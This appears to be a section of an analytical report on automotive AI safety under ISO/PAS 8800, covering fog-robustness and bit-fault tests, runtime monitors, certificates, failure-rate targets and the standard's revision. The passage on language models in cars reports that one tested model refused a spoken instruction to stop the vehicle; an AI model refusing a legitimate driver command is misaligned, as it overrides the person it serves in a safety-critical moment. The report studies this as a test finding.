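The development team in Hawkins's example starts with a network previously used in an autonomous truck and retrains it on the sign images. The team produces many candidate models, keeps those that meet the requirements on the internal test data, and selects the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

Verification under Clause 12 needs separate data, since the team has already used the internal test set to make that choice. In the example, people outside the development team create the verification set. They add extreme conditions and leave the classes unbalanced, unlike those in the training data. Clause 12 requires a pass or fail criterion for every test case. The team must test components individually where possible, then test the integrated AI system, and finally confirm that the safety requirements hold in the vehicle.

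The methods that Clause 12 takes from ISO 26262 were designed for ordinary software, and Skoglund and colleagues recommend adding others for AI. Statistical tests report a metric with a confidence interval. Searches guided by the network's gradients find inputs that are likely to cause errors. Robustness tests add noise or other disturbances to the input and measure how the output changes.

Hawkins tests robustness to fog, which he considers particularly challenging for the vehicle's camera. He uses a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DeepCert*. It blends each pixel *x* of a test image with a fog colour *C*:

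x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the fog colour is left. In the original method, a binary search narrows down the level at which the network begins to misclassify each image. Hawkins reports that his selected model keeps the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

This result is clear and has a pass mark, but what it means on the road is uncertain. The formula applies the same haze to the whole picture, whereas real fog obscures a sign at 80 metres more than one at 10. Someone would also have to establish whether 0.5 corresponds to low, medium or high fog in the list of features. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but he reports no human results for comparison.

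Paterson and colleagues tested six networks, including one called 3B, on cropped pictures of seven speed-limit signs. Hawkins calls his selected model "Model 3b" but does not say whether it is the same network. If it is, his haze curve does not show how a detector performs or how well a network recognizes stop signs.

Their experiments also show why testers should check more than average accuracy. Accuracy for one speed limit barely fell as the haze thickened, but only because the networks assigned a completely fogged image to that class. The method can formally prove that a network classifies an image correctly at every haze level up to a limit. The researchers did this for 30 images on each of their two smallest networks. For the larger networks, they relied on tests, which cannot rule out a failure at an untested haze level.

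If the detector fails in thicker fog, Hawkins suggests more data, design changes or a new agreement with the vehicle's designers, who could restrict driving to lighter fog. He presents a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, and he does not cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. The example shows how the work products fit together, but its numbers would need much more support before they could justify putting the detector on a road.

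### Faulty inputs to a battery-charge estimator

The RISE researchers examined what happens when their battery estimator receives wrong sensor readings. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

Skoglund and colleagues used an existing recurrent network, which processes sequences, trained on data from six discharge cycles of a lithium-ion cell. The network estimates the cell's charge from voltage, current and temperature readings over 300 time steps. The software stores each reading as a 64-bit number. The researchers fixed a single bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the resulting estimates with those from clean data. They did this for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs.

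Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Larger changes in the input did not reliably cause larger errors. When bits stuck at 0, the temperature readings changed most, yet the estimates changed least. The researchers suggest that the network gives its inputs different weights internally, which makes its response hard to predict from the data alone.

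With the eleventh bit of the voltage stuck at 1, significant errors appeared only below about 44% battery charge, so a short test on a full battery would have missed them. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This fault turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would catch. If the tenth bit sticks at 0 instead, the same reading becomes 0.025, which the check would miss because it is within the range.

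The researchers did not test the conventional monitor in their design and left its evaluation to future work. This is a serious gap because the monitor depends partly on voltage, the input whose faults did the most damage. If the monitor and the network read the same faulty sensor, one wrong reading could both distort the estimate and keep the monitor from detecting the danger. The experiment also covered only discharging, although overcharging is the greater hazard.

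### When a monitor can carry the safety requirement

A monitor can take over the whole safety requirement only if it catches every dangerous failure of the network, it uses information that the underlying fault cannot corrupt, and the vehicle can respond safely in time.

A battery monitor with its own temperature sensor could come close to meeting these conditions, because it would measure the danger directly and the car could stop charging. The stop-sign detector is harder to monitor. A conventional program can reject an image that is too dark or noisy, but when the network misses a sign in a good image, its output looks the same as on a road without signs. The monitor would need another source, such as a map of stop signs, and would be only as reliable as that map.

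Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, make a stronger claim for monitors. They present their framework, FAME, as a "certifiable pathway" for AI under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers write safety rules in a formal language called signal temporal logic, and software turns each rule into a monitor. One example is

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

Here G means "always" and F means "at some point within the interval". The rule requires the network's confidence to exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away.

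Yang and Wang tried a similar rule on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector had to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without giving a warning. A monitor checking the rule caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

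These results are encouraging for a first test, but the samples are small. Yang and Wang calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.6% for false alarms. At the upper end, about one ordinary scenario in 28 would trigger an unnecessary intervention, which would be far too many if the response were an emergency stop. They give no interval for the 93.5% detection rate, but the same method gives a range of about 79% to 99%.

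In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects that the network had recognised as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a new rule for such misclassifications, but applying it requires knowing whether the object is truly a pedestrian. A simulator can provide that information, but a car on the road would need another source for it.

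The monitor has the same limit during glare. In one scenario, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared from the detector's output. It would not have raised an alarm for a deer that stepped onto the road during the glare, because the deer would never have appeared in that output.

Yang and Wang also propose dividing an ASIL D function between the network and a monitor that meets a lower level, such as ASIL B. ISO 26262 permits such divisions between sufficiently independent elements but restricts the combinations of levels. If the monitor meets only ASIL B, the network must also meet ASIL B, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to avoid. To leave the network without an ASIL, engineers would have to develop the monitor to ASIL D and show that it catches the dangerous failures, including those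 in which the network reports nothing.

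## Certificates, criticism and the revision of 2026

Yang and Wang offered their monitor as a route to certification, but the car industry uses that word for three things. An auditor can certify a company's process, meaning its procedures, responsibilities and records. An assessor can certify a product, such as a chip or a detector, after examining the evidence for it. And a government authority can grant type approval, which permits a manufacturer to sell a model of vehicle. For the deer detector, a process audit would check that the team has a procedure for deciding how many glare images it needs. A product assessment would examine the number the team chose and the test results. Type approval would concern the whole car.

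### Certificates issued since 2025

The first ISO/PAS 8800 certificates covered processes. The Bradford Era's *MUNIK Receives DEKRA's First ISO/PAS 8800 Certificate for Automotive AI Safety* (2025) reports that MUNIK, an automotive safety firm in Shanghai, announced in April 2025 that the German testing company DEKRA had certified its development process for AI safety. In August 2025, Geely Auto became the first car manufacturer to be certified. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), auditors from SGS-TÜV Saar concluded after several audits that Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" complied fully. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate, which covered management processes at the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a state-owned Chinese car maker.

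None of these certificates states that a particular car or network is safe. Geely's process was new when the auditors approved it, so they could check that it contained the required steps but had little record of how well it worked. Such an audit still has some value because a good procedure can require a team to measure its labelling errors, for example, which the documentation of the large public datasets does not report.

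In March 2026 the chip-design company Synopsys announced the first product certificate, also from SGS-TÜV Saar. *World First* (Suriyanarayanan, 2026) describes the product as a circuit design that protects Ethernet messages inside a vehicle from tampering. The argument for certifying it under an AI specification is that a neural network can react wrongly if its sensor data arrive late or altered. This argument is reasonable. Customers also receive an AI safety analysis and an assurance argument to use in their own. But the circuit draws no inferences from data, and ISO/PAS 8800 normally leaves conventional components to ISO 26262. The certificate therefore offers little guidance on how an assessor would judge an AI component such as a pedestrian detector.

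On 22 October 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified how Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, develops automatic emergency braking. This certificate, which also covers the limits of sensors and perception, is more relevant to the deer accident. However, TÜV SÜD audited Mobileye against ISO 21448, so a supplier can obtain an outside certificate for how it develops a braking function without using ISO/PAS 8800. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) gives no detection rates. Mobileye's chief safety officer said that the auditors had examined reproducible processes, systematic risk assessment and clearly defined responsibilities.

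The auditors SGS-TÜV Saar and TÜV Rheinland helped to develop the specification and now sell audits against it. This gives them expertise, but also a commercial reason to present certificates as more significant than they are. TÜV Rheinland tells prospective customers that the requirements "are not always clearly defined", so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same process.

A certificate from a private company does not replace type approval. TÜV Rheinland claims only that evidence structured according to ISO/PAS 8800 may be relevant to type approval and product liability. A manufacturer may need much more than ISO/PAS 8800, as BMW's experience with its Personal Pilot L3 shows. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which Moritz Werling of BMW wrote with three co-authors, describes the safety work behind that system's regulatory approval. The work drew on ISO/PAS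 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as well as statistical methods that none of the three documents sets out in full.

### Component targets for Level 3 driving

Werling and his co-authors are discussing Level 3 systems when they object that the AI team may lack well-founded target error rates. The industry's scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, but at Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. BMW's Level 3 system allows this in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

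The paper uses a lane-keeping assistant to explain why the difference matters. A violent turn of the wheel would overpower even an attentive driver, so engineers limit the steering force with a simple mechanism developed to ASIL D. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain. The developers might therefore accept one failure in 1,000 hours, and they can demonstrate that rate with a few thousand hours of test driving, without having to calculate how often the camera's network may err.

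That division no longer works without an attentive driver, and perception has to be reliable enough on its own. According to the framework, ISO 21448 calls for component targets at Level 3 and above but is vague about how to derive them.

The framework's own method relies on redundancy. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. With an allowance for the small sample, the estimated probabilities of a miss are

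p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002

and the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so using knowledge of the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

This saving assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose spray from a lorry blinds two of them together in one encounter in 10,000. The car would then fail about ten times as often as the formula predicts, and the engineers would have a 90% chance of seeing no such case in 1,000 encounters. The framework presents independence as an assumption for a first analysis and includes a later step for dependent failures.

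The best defence of ISO/PAS 8800 is that a document about AI components cannot supply these targets, because they depend on each car's brakes, speed and other sensors. The gap lies mainly in ISO 21448. BMW showed that a manufacturer can fill it, but doing so takes statistical expertise that other companies may lack.

### A limit of one failure in 10,000 hours

Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, wants an international standard to turn general principles into measurable limits for automated driving. He describes the new project in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language report from the Chinese state broadcaster CRI. The central limit is a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

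Assessors have noticed the same lack of agreed limits. O'Brien (2025), who assesses products for exida, calls ISO/PAS 8800 "open ended" in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* and says that the field has not yet agreed on how to demonstrate an acceptable level of risk. O'Brien also sees an advantage, because companies can develop their own techniques. In its introduction, ISO justifies the lack of detailed requirements by the variety of AI uses. This is persuasive for a specification covering both engine controllers and pedestrian detectors, but less so for a standard limited to automated driving.

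A limit's usefulness depends partly on whether anyone can test it. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the calculation used earlier for double misses of a pedestrian gives the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence that the limit is met. The last column shows how many cars, driving day and night, would be needed to collect those hours in 30 days.

| Limit | Failure-free hours | Cars for one month |
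|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 42 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4,200 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 420,000 |

An ordinary test fleet can therefore drive enough hours to verify Li's limit. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours, which is still feasible. The limit in the bottom row, equal to the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at ASIL D, is too strict to verify with road tests before release.

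Dividing the limit makes the test harder. If ten subsystems share it equally, each may fail at most once in 100,000 hours, and the fleet needs 300,000 hours to confirm this for all of them at once. Dividing it further by scenario makes the test harder still, because a fleet may spend only a few hours a month in fog at night.

The limit also means little without a definition of failure. At the permitted rate, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would together have about 100 failures a day. This might be acceptable if the typical failure were an unnecessary request for the driver to take over, but not if it were a collision with a pedestrian.

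Finally, the test hours have to represent the roads on which customers will drive. O'Brien describes a method for predicting the failure rate in a new operating domain from test results elsewhere:

λ = Σ λ(x)·p(x)

Here *x* is a context such as low sun, λ(x) is the failure rate in that context and p(x) is the share of driving time spent in it. Suppose a detector fails once in 1,000 hours of low sun and once in 100,000 hours otherwise. If low sun makes up 2% of driving, the overall rate is about one failure in 34,000 hours, well within Li's limit. If it makes up 10%, the rate is about one in 9,200 hours, which exceeds the limit. The method works only if the testers know which contexts matter. O'Brien therefore recommends that developers identify the factors in the data that affect the model's behaviour, check that the training and test sets cover their full range, and confirm that the car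 operates within that range.

### Evidence after a software update

Failure-free hours count only for the software version that drove them, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero after retraining. A manufacturer that updates its model every month, as Joyce and colleagues expect some to do, would permanently need the fleets in the table's last column.

Developers can keep some of the old evidence, for example by running the new network on recordings from the earlier drives and comparing its detections with the old ones. This works well for a detector, whose output does not alter the recorded pictures, but less well for a system that steers, because a different decision would have moved the car elsewhere and changed what the camera saw next.

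Simulation can cover such cases if it is realistic enough. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that in November 2026 ISO published a standard for showing that virtual tests of automated driving are trustworthy. The standard gives developers and regulators a common way to judge simulated results, which could help a manufacturer argue that some of its simulated mileage does not need to be repeated on the road.

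A redundant design also helps, because if only the camera's network has changed, the evidence for radar and lidar may remain valid. The team can then concentrate on the camera and on whether its new errors coincide with those of the other sensors.

These methods replace hours of driving with arguments about why the old or simulated results still apply. Companies would therefore still need the assurance argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires, even with Li's number. The number would give that argument a common target, making it easier to compare two companies' claims and harder for either to choose a convenient threshold.

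### Language models in the car

The criticisms so far assume that a company trains its own network for a defined task. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, considers a manufacturer that buys a general-purpose language model and uses it to turn spoken commands into driving actions. Such a manufacturer usually cannot control the training or trace the data, so it cannot do much of what the data clause of ISO/PAS 8800 specifies.

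The specification defines value alignment as agreement with human values and with what people intend the system to do. Its suggestions include ethical frameworks, adversarial testing (trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reward modelling (training a model on judgements of its answers) and value specification. For a purchased model, value specification may amount to written instructions that the model is supposed to follow. The paper notes that nobody has adequately tested this approach in safety-critical settings, and that reward modelling is expensive and mostly controlled by the model's original developer.

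The researchers tried four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes speech, passes it to a language model and converts the answer into a command for the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands for motorways, junctions and car parks. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers arrived in less than a tenth of a second, but others took many seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second. The experiment shows that such failures occur, but it did not measure how often they would occur in daily driving. Newer models have since replaced the four, so response times may have improved, but the manufacturer still lacks access to the training.

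The paper treats delay as a problem under ISO 21448, so only the criticism of value alignment applies directly to ISO/PAS 8800. The specification can also be defended, because it requires a team to justify its choice of AI technology, and a team that cannot assemble evidence for a language model has a clear reason not to let it control the steering. On this view, the incomplete safety argument in the paper is a correct result. But a manufacturer that wants to make such a model safe rather than just reject it will find little help in a few short sections.

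### Conformity in everyday development

For their Gothenburg thesis of June 2026, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 18 practitioners and researchers, 11 of them working in Sweden. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the two found no company that formally applied it. The specification is voluntary, and its requirements are likely to change, so a company that conforms early may have to redo the work.

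Several participants doubted whether safety standards fit the way their colleagues write software. One said that nobody could prepare a proper safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that auditors generally accept evidence of a reasonable effort. The same participant said that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 when they do not. Another described teams that analyse hazards only after writing the program, when the analysis can no longer shape the design.

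These accounts give reason for caution about process certificates, since an auditor may see better documents than the engineers use. They are weaker evidence about ISO/PAS 8800 itself, because most participants had no practical experience with it and many of the complaints concerned ISO 26262. The Swedish majority among the participants may also have affected the result, because MUNIK, Geely and Dongfeng all obtained their certificates in China.

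The specification includes routes back to earlier stages and periodic checks of the assurance argument to accommodate change. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld still find its V-model hard to combine with continuous software delivery. They recommend conformity checkpoints within each short development cycle, and fewer vehicle variants so that testers have fewer combinations to cover. They also suggest that the next version include guidance for teams that release software continuously.

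Using three documents together adds to the work. Abbaspour and colleagues welcome the clarity that ISO/PAS 8800 brings but say that it further complicates an already complex field. The BMW framework reports duplicated work where the older standards overlap, and possible gaps in responsibility between them. Joyce and his colleagues at the consultancy Critical Systems Labs are more favourable. They argue that AI needed its own treatment rather than a patch on conventional methods. They recommend the specification as an interim solution for aerospace, rail and nuclear systems because its contents are general, which also makes them hard for car makers to apply.

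### The ISO 8800 series

ISO has begun to replace the specification, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned proposals for a new publicly available specification in two parts, PAS 8800-1 and PAS 8800-2, at the preliminary stage. On 7 October 2026 it registered 8800-1 and 8800-2 as projects for full International Standards. That status should give the requirements more authority once ISO publishes them.

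ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts for the whole series. *Part 2* will contain the life cycle and general requirements for any AI technology and any use in a vehicle. The 2024 document concentrates on machine learning, whereas the new series will leave such detail to later parts on specific methods and applications. This structure could address several criticisms, because a later part could, for instance, deal with language models or set numerical limits for automated driving without imposing them on engine controllers. But ISO has only just registered the first two parts, and the general requirements will come before the detailed ones that developers have found missing.

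Two technical reports may help in the meantime. The ISO group responsible for the 2024 specification began work on both on 2 June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists the first as TR 25016, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and the second as TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The first could add to the few worked examples that developers have now, such as the stop-sign detector and the battery estimator. The second could recommend a better measure than average precision for a stop-sign detector, but could not require anyone to use it, because technical reports provide information and do not set requirements.

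The project that Li described is harder to identify because CRI gives no ISO number for it. CRI reported on 8 September 2026 that China's standards administration had approved the project's launch, and that Chinese and US experts would lead it jointly, with specialists from Germany, France and Japan taking part. Besides the failure rate, it is to cover system architecture, datasets, hardware, fault diagnosis and redundancy. Its emphasis on measurement resembles that of TR 25026, but Li speaks of a standard with binding limits, which a technical report cannot contain. It also seems too specific to automated driving for Part 2 of the new series, though it could become a later part.

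Companies certified against the 2024 text will have to compare their processes with the new requirements once these are published. Much of their work should carry over if the life cycle stays similar. A numerical limit would require more work, because an auditor who approves a procedure for setting thresholds has not checked whether any network meets them.
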